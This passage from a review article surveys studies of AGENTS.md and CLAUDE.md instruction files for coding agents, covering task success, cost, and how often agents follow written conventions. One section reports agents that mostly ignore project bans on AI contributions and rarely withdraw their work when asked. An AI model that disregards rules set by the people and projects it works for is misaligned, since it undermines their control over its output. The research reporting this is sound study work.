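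Real instruction files often mix generated and developer-written text. In the census, Zarzycki found that developers edited instruction sets with a generator's signature about as often as the others (82.4% against 81.7%). The generated files in this experiment were unedited first drafts, so the results apply best to teams that run the generator and never edit its output.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* has softened its conclusion over time. An earlier abstract stated that instruction files tend to reduce task success. The version for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reported no improvement, and the current version concludes that the files do not generally improve success. People may still quote the claim that the files reduce success, but the current results do not support it.

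A smaller study with newer models also found no benefit. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python repositories: a package manager (pdm), a toolkit for Google's Firebase cloud service, and a compiler called opshin. He turned merged pull requests (proposed changes that the maintainers had accepted) into tasks and used the tests from each pull request to judge the agent's work. Codex attempted 17 tasks and Claude Code 15 of the same ones. Each agent made three attempts per task in each condition, for a total of 288 runs that Khatri could evaluate:

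| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No project information | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The full AGENTS.md in its prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance, and with so few tasks the study could have missed even a large effect. Most tasks were also uninformative, because an agent either solved them every time or never did. Khatri had added four tasks that Codex solved only some of the time, and a file had the best chance of making a difference on these. Codex succeeded in 58% of attempts at them without the file and 42% with it.

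The two studies overlap slightly, since Gloaguen's benchmark also includes opshin. Still, their results across six models from three companies consistently show that an ordinary instruction file has at most a modest effect on whether a Python change passes its tests.

### Whether missing facts caused the failures

Khatri examined four failures in which the agent's code came close to passing, to see whether one more piece of information would have let the agent succeed. In a Firebase task, the correct solution refreshed a login token before it expired, but the agent waited for a request to fail, then refreshed the token and tried again. In an opshin task, the agent found the relevant rule in the code but connected the check incorrectly. A third task required a subtle optimization, which the agent built completely but with a bug. The fourth depended on difficult reasoning about types. Khatri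 concludes that the agents lacked engineering skill rather than knowledge of the repository.

He then reran the two tasks that seemed to depend most on project conventions, using both agents under all three conditions. The AGENTS.md file never turned a failing task into a passing one. On the Firebase task, Claude Code succeeded in two of three attempts without the file, one of three with it and none of three with the wiki. These are far too few attempts to conclude that the file did harm.

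Skill and knowledge are harder to separate than this suggests. Khatri himself describes the gap in the opshin task with the misconnected check as one of "exact behavioral specification", and a person can write down a specification. The Firebase maintainers could have put "Refresh login tokens before they expire" in their file. The four cases support the narrower claim that a general guide to the repository, written before anyone knew the task, is unlikely to contain the detail on which that task depends.

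A side experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues suggests that agents make good use of details about the specific task. They rewrote the SWE-bench Lite issues in the style of their own benchmark, with clear steps for reproducing each bug and a precise description of the required behavior for each new feature. Without any instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that rewrote the issues had seen the correct fix and was instructed not to reveal it, so the new descriptions may still contain some hints. But the improvement of 14 to 17 percentage points is several times larger than any average effect of an instruction file in the same study.

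### What agents did with the files

Code overviews, the most popular kind of project information, may be the least useful. Of the 12 developer-written files in Gloaguen's benchmark, 8 contained an overview, and 4 of those described the directories one by one. Nearly all the files that Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen generated had an overview too. Yet the instruction files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps any agent took before first touching a file that the correct solution changes, as they should have if overviews helped agents find the right part of the code.

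GPT-5.1 mini even took longer with the instruction file. It ran several commands to find the file and then read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put the text in its context window. The map probably saved the other agents very little because listing the folders and searching for a function name takes only a few steps.

Overviews may still be useful, since they might help an agent understand how the parts of a project fit together even if they don't help it find each part faster. When the researchers deleted the overview from generated files, GPT-5.2's success on the new tasks fell from 68.1% to 62.3%. The drop could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and the same deletion made almost no difference on SWE-bench Lite.

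The agents did use what they read. They ran `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Part of the difference arises because files tend to mention the tools their projects already use. Even so, agents ignoring the file is an unlikely explanation for the flat success rates.

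With an instruction file, the agents also ran more tests, searched and read more code, and wrote to more files. GPT-5.2 produced 20% more reasoning tokens (text in which the model works through the problem before acting) with files written by developers. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the added instructions make a task harder because the agent has to follow them as well as solve the problem. There is little sign in the success rates that the extra testing caught mistakes. An agent can only run the tests it can see, and the hidden tests may check something else.

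One project fact seemed to improve Claude Code's behavior. The opshin file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, much like the 12-minute line in the payments file. Without this information, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. That fell to 2.44 times with the AGENTS.md in its prompt and 1.67 times with the same text in a wiki page. In both cases, its average time per attempt fell from about 45 minutes to 34, without a matching improvement in its success rate.

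This fits the hypothesis well, since an agent can learn how long a test suite takes only by running it. However, Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment, and the count of test runs comes from four tasks, one of which showed a slight opposite effect. Codex took about as long with the warning as without it.

### Running time and cost

The main evidence that instruction files save time comes from *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 124 merged pull requests from 10 repositories and asked Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, to recreate each change with and without the repository's AGENTS.md. All the changes were small, with at most 100 lines in at most five files. The researchers included only repositories whose AGENTS.md described the project and covered its conventions and architecture.

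| Median per task | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 98.6 seconds | 70.3 seconds | −28.6% |
| Output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.6% |
| Input tokens | 116,609 | 120,587 | +3.4% |

The reductions in time and output were statistically significant, but the small rise in median input was not. An agent reads far more than it writes, so a 16.6% cut in output does not cut the bill by 16.6%. Mean input fell by about 10%, because the file helped most with a few very expensive runs.

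Lulla and colleagues looked at 50 of the tasks to confirm that the agent had made a substantial change of the right kind, but they did not test whether any changes were correct. An agent that finishes sooner may have avoided needless searching or skipped a check that would have caught a bug, and without test results nobody can tell which happened here.

Gloaguen and colleagues found the opposite effect on cost, which rose by an average of 20 to 23% per task with generated files and by up to 19% with developers' files. Developers' files also added 3.34 steps per task. The length of the files didn't explain the increase, which suggests that it came from the extra activity the instructions prompted. In support of this explanation, deleting the section about testing from generated files cut GPT-5.2's average cost per task from $0.47 to $0.37 on the new benchmark and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench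 Lite, with no significant change in success.

A 20% cost increase might be worth paying if the additional tests prevented failures. On this evidence, a generated file makes the agent do more work without producing more working code.

### Rules that contain no project information

If a file helps because of the information in it, replacing that information with irrelevant text should remove the benefit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. They collected 679 rule files, containing 25,532 rules, from GitHub and tested selections of them in Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks were 58 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. The researchers chose issues that the agent solved 30% to 70% of the time, so that the success rate could rise or fall with the rules.

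| Rules in the file | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Chosen at random | 63.8% |
| Curated by the researchers | 63.8% |
| From popular files | 60.3% |
| From files for the wrong domain | 58.6% |
| From files for the right domain | 56.9% |
| In shuffled order | 56.9% |
| Left in their original format | 56.9% |

Every set of rules beat the empty file, and random rules did as well as curated ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rules work by "priming", in which orderly technical text leads the model to work more carefully, whatever the text says. This would be the only one of the four studies in which files raise task success, and it would also be evidence against the idea that they do so by supplying facts.

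The gain itself is doubtful, however. No single set of rules differed significantly from the empty file. The researchers rely instead on all seven sets coming out ahead, which would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent (p = 0.008). But they are not independent, because all seven use the same baseline. The agent attempted each task only once for that baseline, so one unlucky round without rules would make every set look good.

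Their second experiment suggests that this is what happened. They ran the agent three times without rules on the same 58 tasks, and it passed 60.3% on average. Random and curated rules beat that baseline by 3.5 points, while four of the other sets fell below it. In the same experiment, pass rates stayed about level as the number of rules rose from 0 to 50. If just having rules made the agent more careful, the pass rate should have jumped when the first rules were added.

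The paper's title refers to a comparison between telling an agent what to avoid and telling it what to do. The researchers wrote 18 general rules and removed them one at a time, testing the agent on 35 tasks. Without the rule "Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features", the agent passed seven fewer tasks, a drop of 20 percentage points. It passed three fewer without the rule against new dependencies and two fewer without the rule against editing unrelated files. But it passed five more tasks without the rule to follow the existing code style, five more without the rule to read existing tests, and four more without the rule to handle edge cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise developers to write prohibitions and to be wary of positive instructions.

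This is plausible because a capable agent can already fix a bug. An instruction to read all the related tests adds work, while "do not refactor" matters only when the agent is about to make changes the fix doesn't need. SWE-bench also rewards small fixes, as the researchers acknowledge, so a rule against unnecessary changes suits the benchmark.

But the evidence is weak. Only the rule about refactoring had a significant effect on its own, and that effect would not remain significant after correcting for the 18 rules tested. The results for the rule against new dependencies were also inconsistent. Removing it from the full set suggested that it helped, but when the researchers tested each rule alone on 17 tasks that the agent usually solved, it was among the three most harmful, with four failures. A rerun without any rules produced about two failures on those tasks, so chance could explain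 much of the apparent harm and help. With all 18 rules, the agent passed 65.7% of the 35 tasks, compared with 68.6% to 74.3% with no rules.

None of the 18 rules contains a fact about a particular project. They could go in any repository's instruction file, so their failure to help is little evidence about whether a line such as "the tests need a local PostgreSQL database" would help.

Zhang and colleagues also compared files containing ten rules of a single type. Rules about tools and process did best, at 63.8%, followed by safety at 60.3%, code style at 56.9% and architecture at 53.4%. This order fits the hypothesis, with commands at the top and descriptions of structure at the bottom, but differences this large easily arise by chance (p = 0.55).

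### When the model lacks the fact

Popular Python projects make it hard to show that information helps, because the models have seen a great deal of Python in training and the projects tend to be well documented. Gloaguen and colleagues generated instruction files, then deleted the rest of the documentation and the example code from each repository. Under these conditions, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A generated file is largely a summary of existing documentation, so it becomes useful when the agent can't read the original. The gain is small, but it is in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

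A stronger example comes from Vercel, which makes Next.js, a framework for building websites. Version 16 introduced functions that were missing from the models' training data, so agents tended to write code for older versions. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that an agent with no documentation passed 53% of tasks focused on these functions. The pass rate rose to 100% after Vercel put an index of the Next.js documentation in AGENTS.md, with an instruction to consult the documents rather than rely on memory.

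The company also tried the same documentation as a "skill", a package of instructions that the agent can choose to open. The agent did not open it in 56% of cases, and its pass rate stayed at 53%. Telling the agent in AGENTS.md to use the skill raised the rate to 79%, so the information had to reach the model to help. The index took up only 8 kilobytes because it listed where to find each document and left the agent to open the ones it needed.

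Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* extends the test to 12 agents on 21 tasks, as of March 2026, and all of them did better with the documentation. Several are the same models that gained little or nothing in the Python studies:

| Model | Next.js tasks without the documentation | With it | Effect of developers' files on Python tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 86% | 73.2% to 70.3% (Gloaguen and colleagues) |
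| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% | 53.3% to 55.6% (Khatri) |

The Python results therefore can't be due to the models being unable to use instruction files. The results more likely depend on what the file contains and how hard that information is to find elsewhere.

These numbers come from a vendor with a product to promote, and the tests are few. According to the footnote, the second column shows "additional evals" that passed with the documentation. If Next.js reran only the tasks an agent had failed, the score could never go down, and some of the gain would come from having a second try. That could account for a few points, but probably not for Sonnet 4.6 going from 14 tasks to 21. The unread skill is a useful control because it left the score unchanged.

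The Next.js development server now automatically adds a block to the project's instruction file warning that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training. Zarzycki found this block in 44 of the 5,998 instruction sets he analyzed.

### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Lulla and colleagues measured speed, while the other three studies concentrated on success. An agent can reach the same answer sooner, as Claude Code apparently did on opshin, so running time can fall without the pass rate changing.

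Khatri suggests that differences in difficulty explain the rest. A file can only make a visible difference on tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and those tasks vary by agent. Of the 15 tasks that both of his agents attempted, 6 were borderline for one but not the other. Two experiments with the same tasks but different agents could therefore reach different conclusions about the same file.

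This is a good reason to choose test tasks separately for each agent, but it doesn't resolve the conflict Khatri had in mind. He describes Gloaguen's study as one of Claude models and Lulla's as one of Codex, but two of Gloaguen's four agents ran in Codex and only one was a Claude model. Lulla and colleagues didn't measure success, so the two studies don't disagree about it. Khatri's other suggestion, that Lulla's savings come from the mechanics of adding text to the prompt, also fails, because more text would increase the input, while the savings were in output and running time.

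The wording of the tasks may matter more. In both Gloaguen's new benchmark and Lulla's experiment, a language model that had seen the correct change wrote the task description. Developers often type something vaguer, such as "fix the refund page", and an instruction file might then supply details that the researchers' descriptions already included. When Gloaguen and colleagues used the original, less precise SWE-bench issues, a generated file lowered GPT-5.2's success by 2% and raised Qwen's by 2%. With the rewritten issues, it lowered GPT-5.2's success by 4% and Qwen's by 2%. The files did slightly better with the vaguer wording for both models, but the differences are too small to rely on.

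The studies still disagree on whether instruction files make agents generate more or less text. In Lulla's experiment, GPT-5.2-Codex wrote 16.6% less with developers' files, while in Gloaguen's, GPT-5.2, a close relative in the same harness, produced 20% more reasoning with them. Lulla's tasks were small by design, and the files had to cover three set topics, so they may have contained more description and fewer orders to run checks. Lulla and colleagues speculate that descriptions of the project's structure saved the agent some exploration. Gloaguen's step counts are evidence against that, at least for the repositories in that benchmark. Khatri, using GPT-5.5 in Codex, found almost no change in time or output. Finding the cause would require running the same files and tasks through both set-ups, which nobody has done.

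### Python and newer models

Three of the four studies used only Python, and Lulla and colleagues don't report results by language. Python is a poor match for where people use these files, since 24.3% of Python projects in the census had one, compared with 40.8% of TypeScript projects. Gloaguen and colleagues note that models may already know Python's usual tools and packages, which would cancel the benefit of a file that describes them. A less common language with unusual build tools might give different results. The Next.js tests use another language, but they also use functions that were new to the models, so they can't isolate the effect of language.

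The newest models in the four studies, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are also several generations behind their makers' latest. Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, which tests models on tasks for a different web framework, lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 100% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 97%. As in the librarian study, scores this high leave little room for improvement, although harder tasks would leave more.

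Better models also need less of the general advice in these files. In *Cortex*, Giampieri (2026) built a system that adds and removes an agent's rules according to measured results. He tested it on a repository with a few conventions that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to break. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 already followed most of those conventions, and the rules added little.

Zhang and colleagues expect this trend to continue for advice on how to write code, but not for a project's own priorities, which a model can't learn in training. The same reasoning applies to private facts. A future model may write better retry code, but it can't know that this card processor completes refunds after a timeout unless somebody has recorded it. Khatri leaves open whether a file would help if it contained a fact the agent provably could not infer, and none of the four studies tested such a file.

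## Whether agents follow the written conventions

The studies in the previous section evaluated instruction files by whether the agent's code passed functional tests. Those tests don't show whether the agent followed the file's conventions, because it could follow all of them or none and get the same score.

The payments file asks for identifiers as strings. A response about refund 17 could contain `"id": "17"` or `"id": 17`, and a test that checks for the right refund will accept both unless it also checks the type. The team may want strings because JavaScript can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion exactly, so a web page that receives a very long numeric identifier may look up the wrong refund. A test that uses refund 17 won't catch this. If the team adds a test that accepts only strings, the format becomes a functional requirement, and the agent can learn of it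 when the test fails. Until then, the agent can learn the team's preference only from the instruction file, the surrounding code or a reviewer.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, measured how often coding agents break a project's written rules even when they solve the issue. They turned the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects into 823 rules that a program can check, then had four models in two harnesses work through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, including the commit and the pull request. In runs that solved the issue, the agent broke, on average, 7.7 of the 22.6 rules that applied. One patch for Django, a web framework, passed every test but used `assertTrue` where the project's guidelines require `assertIs`. General programming skill isn't enough to infer some of these rules. For instance, Django requires an issue number in the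 commit message, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one.

When the researchers gave the agents all of a project's rules in one local file, compliance rose by about 9 percentage points, while the average share of solved issues changed by less than one point. A benchmark that measured only task success would not have shown the improvement in compliance.

### How to measure compliance

To measure compliance with a convention, a researcher has to find every place where it applies and check whether the agent followed it there. This requires inspecting the code and the record of the agent's commands, which the tests can't do. A short program can check a rule about comments or identifiers. For a rule such as "summarize the change briefly", researchers usually use another language model to judge compliance.

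The effect of a line in an instruction file is the compliance rate with the line minus the rate at which agents do the same thing without it. In an experiment described below, four agents wrote an endpoint in a project with no existing endpoints to copy, and all 60 attempts returned identifiers as numbers. If the payments file had asked for numbers, compliance would have been 100%, but the instruction would have had no effect.

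Compliance rates also depend on what researchers count. Suppose a rule requires a comment in every function, and an agent writes ten functions in one session but forgets the comment in one. Its compliance is 90% if researchers count functions and 0% if they count sessions in which every function complied. Published studies use both methods, so they can report very different rates for similar behavior.

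### Existing code and written rules

The most favorable evidence that agents follow written conventions comes from *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 5,625 trials with four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and two GPT models, gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol, in Codex. Most trials used a small task-management service that the researchers had built. The service had three endpoints for tasks and three for projects, each in its own file, and the agent had to add an endpoint that returns a single task.

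The researchers chose six pairs of implementations that pass the same hidden tests. One pair differed in whether identifiers were strings or numbers, and another in whether the code returned the data directly or inside an outer field called `data`, which they call an envelope. They then varied what the agent could learn from the repository and the instructions, and ran each set-up 15 times.

With no endpoints to copy, the agents made the same choice on each pair in 359 of 360 trials. For example, they returned numeric identifiers and used no envelope. The researchers then restored the six endpoints, all written with the opposite choices. The agents followed the existing code instead of their own defaults, also in 359 of 360 trials.

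The task description in these trials asked the agent to follow the conventions of the existing code, so the imitation was not purely spontaneous. Many projects give the same advice, and it works well as long as the code is consistent. When the code was mixed, the outcome depended on which files held which version, and code for the same kind of resource mattered most. When all three task endpoints used one version and all three project endpoints used the other, the agents matched the task endpoints in 96% of trials. In 22 of 45 such sessions with string identifiers in the project files, Sonnet explicitly discussed the conflicting format in its transcript but still followed the task files.

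Even among the three task files, the result could depend on which ones used string identifiers. gpt-6-sol used strings in 0 of 15 attempts when they were in the files for creating and updating tasks, but in 15 of 15 when they were in the files for updating and listing tasks. The file for listing tasks may have more influence because it reads data, as the new endpoint does, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

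If all of the payments team's existing handlers already return string identifiers, the agent will probably copy them, and the line in the file adds little. The line matters most if the team adopted the convention recently and the older handlers still return numbers.

Zhu and colleagues tested this situation directly. They wrote all six endpoints the opposite way from the desired choice, so that only an explicit instruction could lead the agent there. For this they used Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-6-sol and two of the pairs, identifiers and envelopes. A trial succeeded only if the code passed the hidden tests and made the desired choice:

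| Guidance in the task description | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example of the desired choice | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The example worked every time with gpt-6-sol. With Sonnet, it worked in 8 of 15 trials for envelopes and in none of 15 for identifiers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an example acts as one more precedent alongside six conflicting ones in the repository, while a rule can resolve the conflict. Advice to put code examples in the instruction file, such as GitHub's, should therefore add that an example that contradicts the existing code needs a sentence explaining which one to follow.

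The written rule in this experiment contained such a sentence. After asking for string identifiers, it added, "This instruction takes precedence over the ID representations used by existing handlers." The payments file only has "Return identifiers as strings, not as numbers". That line might work nearly as well, but Zhu and colleagues did not test a rule without the statement of priority.

In a separate comparison, the researchers moved the rule from the task description to CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The rule succeeded in all 60 trials in either place. They then tested the rule in four open-source projects in Python, Go and TypeScript, where the existing code returned data without an envelope. Without a rule, none of 120 trials produced the envelope and passed the tests. With a rule in the instruction file, 117 did. All three failures came from Sonnet in one of the Python projects.

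### The same rule on every function

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) found much lower compliance with an easier rule. The file required the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked` and gave an internal audit system as the reason. Agents do not write this comment by chance; it appeared in none of the 1,669 functions from sessions without the file.

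McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6 and mostly on a template for Next.js websites. With the rule in the file, 60 to 68% of functions had the comment, depending on how he had arranged the file. He varied four features of the arrangement:

| What varied | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| File length, from 25 to 500 lines | 60.0% to 67.7% |
| Position of the rule, from top to bottom | 61.8% to 67.7% |
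| One file, two files, or two plus files in subfolders | 61.7% to 68.2% |
| A contradictory rule in a second file: absent or present | 63.7% and 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For length and for the contradictory rule, a further analysis gave positive evidence that the effect is close to zero. For position and the number of files, McMillan could rule out only effects larger than about six points.

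In this experiment, the 500-line file did slightly better than the 25-line one, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advice to keep files under 200 lines. A team has little reason to expect better compliance from cutting a 400-line file in half, though much longer files might still cause trouble and a short file costs less to process. The contradictory rule, which forbade most comments inside functions, also did less harm than Anthropic's warning about conflicting instructions would suggest.

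Compliance varied much more with the task than with the file. On two small tasks that usually needed only one function, compliance was 83 to 84%. On three larger tasks, which averaged 15 to 18 functions, it was 73% for adding a login system, 71% for building a dashboard and 45% for reorganizing an existing sidebar. Only the sidebar task consisted mainly of changing existing code, so it is unclear whether that caused its lower compliance.

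Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code followed Zhu's envelope rule in 95% of trials on real projects and McMillan's comment rule on about two thirds of functions. The model and harness were the same, apart from any difference in version, so the gap must come mostly from the rules and the tasks. Zhu's rule applied once per session, to the endpoint the user had asked for, while McMillan's applied repeatedly, including to small helper functions the agent wrote along the way. Repetition can't explain the whole gap, because compliance with McMillan's rule was only about 83% even on single-function tasks. The agent may also be more likely to omit the comment because it has nothing to do with the work itself, whereas writing an endpoint requires deciding the shape of its response. Neither study tested this explanation.

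Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. In McMillan's main set of sessions, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, a rule with a 75% chance of being followed on one function would have about a 57% chance fourteen functions later.

The underlying pattern is less regular than the average. Compliance did not decline steadily in the login task. In the dashboard task, it fell steeply for components (the reusable pieces of a page). The comment appeared on 98% of components among the first three functions, 66% of those from the fourth to the fifteenth, and 14% of those after that. Compliance stayed high throughout for functions for whole pages and layouts. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, but 55% of the functions after it still had the comment, so agents did not usually start well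 and then drop the rule for good.

McMillan noticed the decline while analyzing the data and had not set out to test it, so it needs confirmation. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* preregistered a similar prediction, that violations would become more frequent by the third step of a task, but the result was inconclusive. McMillan's agents also worked from a single prompt with no further user messages. The decline might be sharper in longer conversations, or smaller if the harness reloads the file along the way.

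### Wording and vagueness

McMillan used one wording throughout. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tried four wordings of nearly the same rule, this time for Python. They added it as the last line of real instruction files, using 86 tasks from the benchmark that Gloaguen and colleagues had built. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every new or modified function had the comment:

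| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command: "Add the comment…" | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| The same command with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| Condition: "If you add or modify…" | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prohibition: "Never add or modify… without…" | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The plain command did well on both Claude models. The conditional version did worse than the two commands on every model where wording made a significant difference. Tsuchida and colleagues think a condition is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether it applies. Adding a reason had no consistent effect. It tripled compliance on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and cut it by 22 points on Sonnet 5. Most directives in Zarzycki's census give no reason, and these results are too inconsistent to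 predict whether adding one would help a given agent.

The experiment tested each wording with a single sentence, so the differences might come from those particular sentences rather than from commands and conditions in general. The difference between models is harder to dismiss. One developer's agent could follow a rule in a shared AGENTS.md in three quarters of sessions, while another's almost never follows the same rule. The two open models ran in qwen-code, a different harness from the one used for the Claude models, so either the model or the harness could be responsible for their poor results.

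All these rules are precise, which makes compliance easy to measure and probably easier to achieve. Much of what projects ask of contributors is less precise. Dang and colleagues extracted 1,759 rules from project documentation, but compliance can be checked from an agent's run for only 989 of them. Nobody knows how well agents follow the other 770, or instructions like "keep functions readable".

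Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, provide a partial comparison between vague and specific instructions. They studied open-source projects that have rules for AI-assisted work, such as a requirement to disclose it. In one condition, AGENTS.md contained a general reminder to comply with the repository's AI contribution policy. In another, it contained the exact text of the rule. For projects that require disclosure, these are the shares of runs that complied:

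| Agent | No reminder | General reminder | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 37% | 77% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% | 31% | 60% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 14% | 20% |

The exact rule did better than the reminder with every agent, although each percentage comes from only about 30 runs. With the reminder, the agent still had to find the policy and work out what it required. Zhu's agents had a similar problem when they were told in the task description to follow existing conventions but the code was inconsistent.

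### Rules the agent has to look up

Most repositories keep some of their conventions outside the instruction file, in a contributor guide or a pull request template. Harnesses don't load these files at the start of a session, so the agent has to decide to open them. Yang and colleagues found that when AGENTS.md had neither the rule nor a reminder, agents opened the file with the relevant policy in 12 of 347 cases. In 242 of the 248 violations in those runs, the agent never opened the policy.

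GPT-5.5 ran the checks that a project required in 92% of unaided runs, while GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 4%. GPT-5.5 evidently tends to run checks whatever the project's policy, so its high rate is not evidence that the policy influenced it.

Agents consult a project's rules much more often when the rules are in a local file than when they are at a web address. In one condition tested by Dang and colleagues, the task prompt gave the address of the project's documentation and told the agent to consult it before starting. Agents tried to fetch it in only 28.9% of runs and obtained text from it in 12.6%. Within the same harness, the rate of attempts varied from 76% of runs for GPT-5.6 Luna to 3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the researchers put the rules in one local file and told the agent to read it, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs.

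How much the local file helped depended on the kind of rule. In OpenHands, one of the two harnesses, compliance changed as follows:

| What the rules cover | Web address only | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Git and commit messages | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull requests and release notes | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Code quality checks | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
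| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |

Agents already followed most style rules without reading them, which Dang and colleagues attribute to habits learned in training. Rules about commit messages improved the most, probably because they are specific to each project and easy to follow. As with the results on existing code, a written convention makes the largest difference when neither the model's habits nor the surrounding files lead to the right choice. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because a language model wrote the programs that check the rules, and two reviewers accepted 87% of the programs they sampled.

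Agents do not always follow the rules they load. When Yang and colleagues quoted a project's verification rule in AGENTS.md, compliance barely rose, with GPT-5.3-Codex running the required checks in 8% of runs, up from 4%. They also tried giving feedback after the agent had finished, in a message that named the broken rule and asked the agent to fix the submission. The same agent then ran the checks in all 27 runs that had failed. In their abstract, Yang and colleagues credit reminders, quotations and feedback with improving verification, but only feedback clearly did so.

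The feedback might have worked because it came just when the rule applied, or because it was a direct request rather than one line of background text. GPT-5.3-Codex could run the checks but usually didn't when the rule was only in its instruction file.

Some of the projects ban AI contributions altogether, and agents rarely obeyed these bans. With the ban quoted in AGENTS.md, GPT-5.5 declined to contribute in 3 of 30 runs and the other agents never did. When a message pointed out the violation and asked the agents to withdraw their work, Sonnet 4.6 did so most often, in 7 of 30 runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that add a step to their work but resist those that would undo it. The ban also contradicted the user's request to fix an issue, whereas an agent can follow an ordinary convention, such as returning identifiers as strings, and still complete the requested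 work.

### Files with many rules

Zhu, McMillan and Tsuchida each measured one rule at a time, whereas real instruction files usually contain many. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a real workload, using 60 coding assignments that each had several user messages and 25 to 35 rules. The rules were spread over the system prompt, the project's instruction file, the user's messages, and the descriptions of tools and skills. Twelve models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied.

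Those rates are no lower than McMillan's for a single measured rule, so they give no sign that models follow each rule much less often when there are thirty. The comparison is loose, because models might follow many of the thirty rules without being told to. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models follow instructions less well as more are added, but none of the coding experiments in this section varied only the number of rules. The chance of obeying every rule certainly falls as the number grows. In *OctoBench*, by Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), where each task had about 33 checks, eight models passed 80 to 86% of the individual checks but passed every check in only 10 to 28% of tasks.

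Huang and colleagues also tried to distinguish following a rule from doing the same thing by default. They ran tasks with a rule left out and used the results, along with human curators' judgment, to label the rules that go against a model's defaults. All twelve models did worse on those rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest score, dropped from 85.9% to 78.6%.

The true gap could be wider. A language model helped decide 87% of the verdicts, and in an earlier check its verdicts matched human reviewers' only 69% of the time. Among rules that a program could check without the language model, the average gap was 13 points, though that group contains different kinds of rules. The direction of the gap, which was the same for every model, is therefore more reliable than the exact scores. Teams write down a convention mainly when they expect the agent to do something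 else, and agents follow those rules least.

In the main part of the experiment, each rule appeared in whatever place suited it, so the results can't show whether the instruction file is a better or worse place for rules than another. A smaller pilot tested this with nine older models and four pairs of contradictory rules. The researchers put one rule in one place and its opposite in another, then swapped them. On average, the models followed rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's message equally often, and favored all three over rules in tool and skill descriptions.

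This result fits Zhu's finding that a rule works as well in the instruction file as in the task description, but it conflicts with the statement on the AGENTS.md website that anything the user types in the chat overrides the file. The pilot suggests that if a developer on the payments team asks for numeric identifiers in one particular response, the agent might follow the file instead. Four artificial conflicts are too few to predict how often that would happen, and only six of the nine models individually showed the overall order. A developer who wants an exception can remove the doubt by stating in the request that it overrides the file.

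## When following the file makes the code worse

An agent can follow every line of its instruction file and still write worse code than it would have without the file. This can happen when a line conflicts with what the task requires, is out of date, or comes from someone whose instructions the agent should not have followed. A compliance score counts all of these cases as successes because the agent followed the line.

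### A sound rule applied too widely

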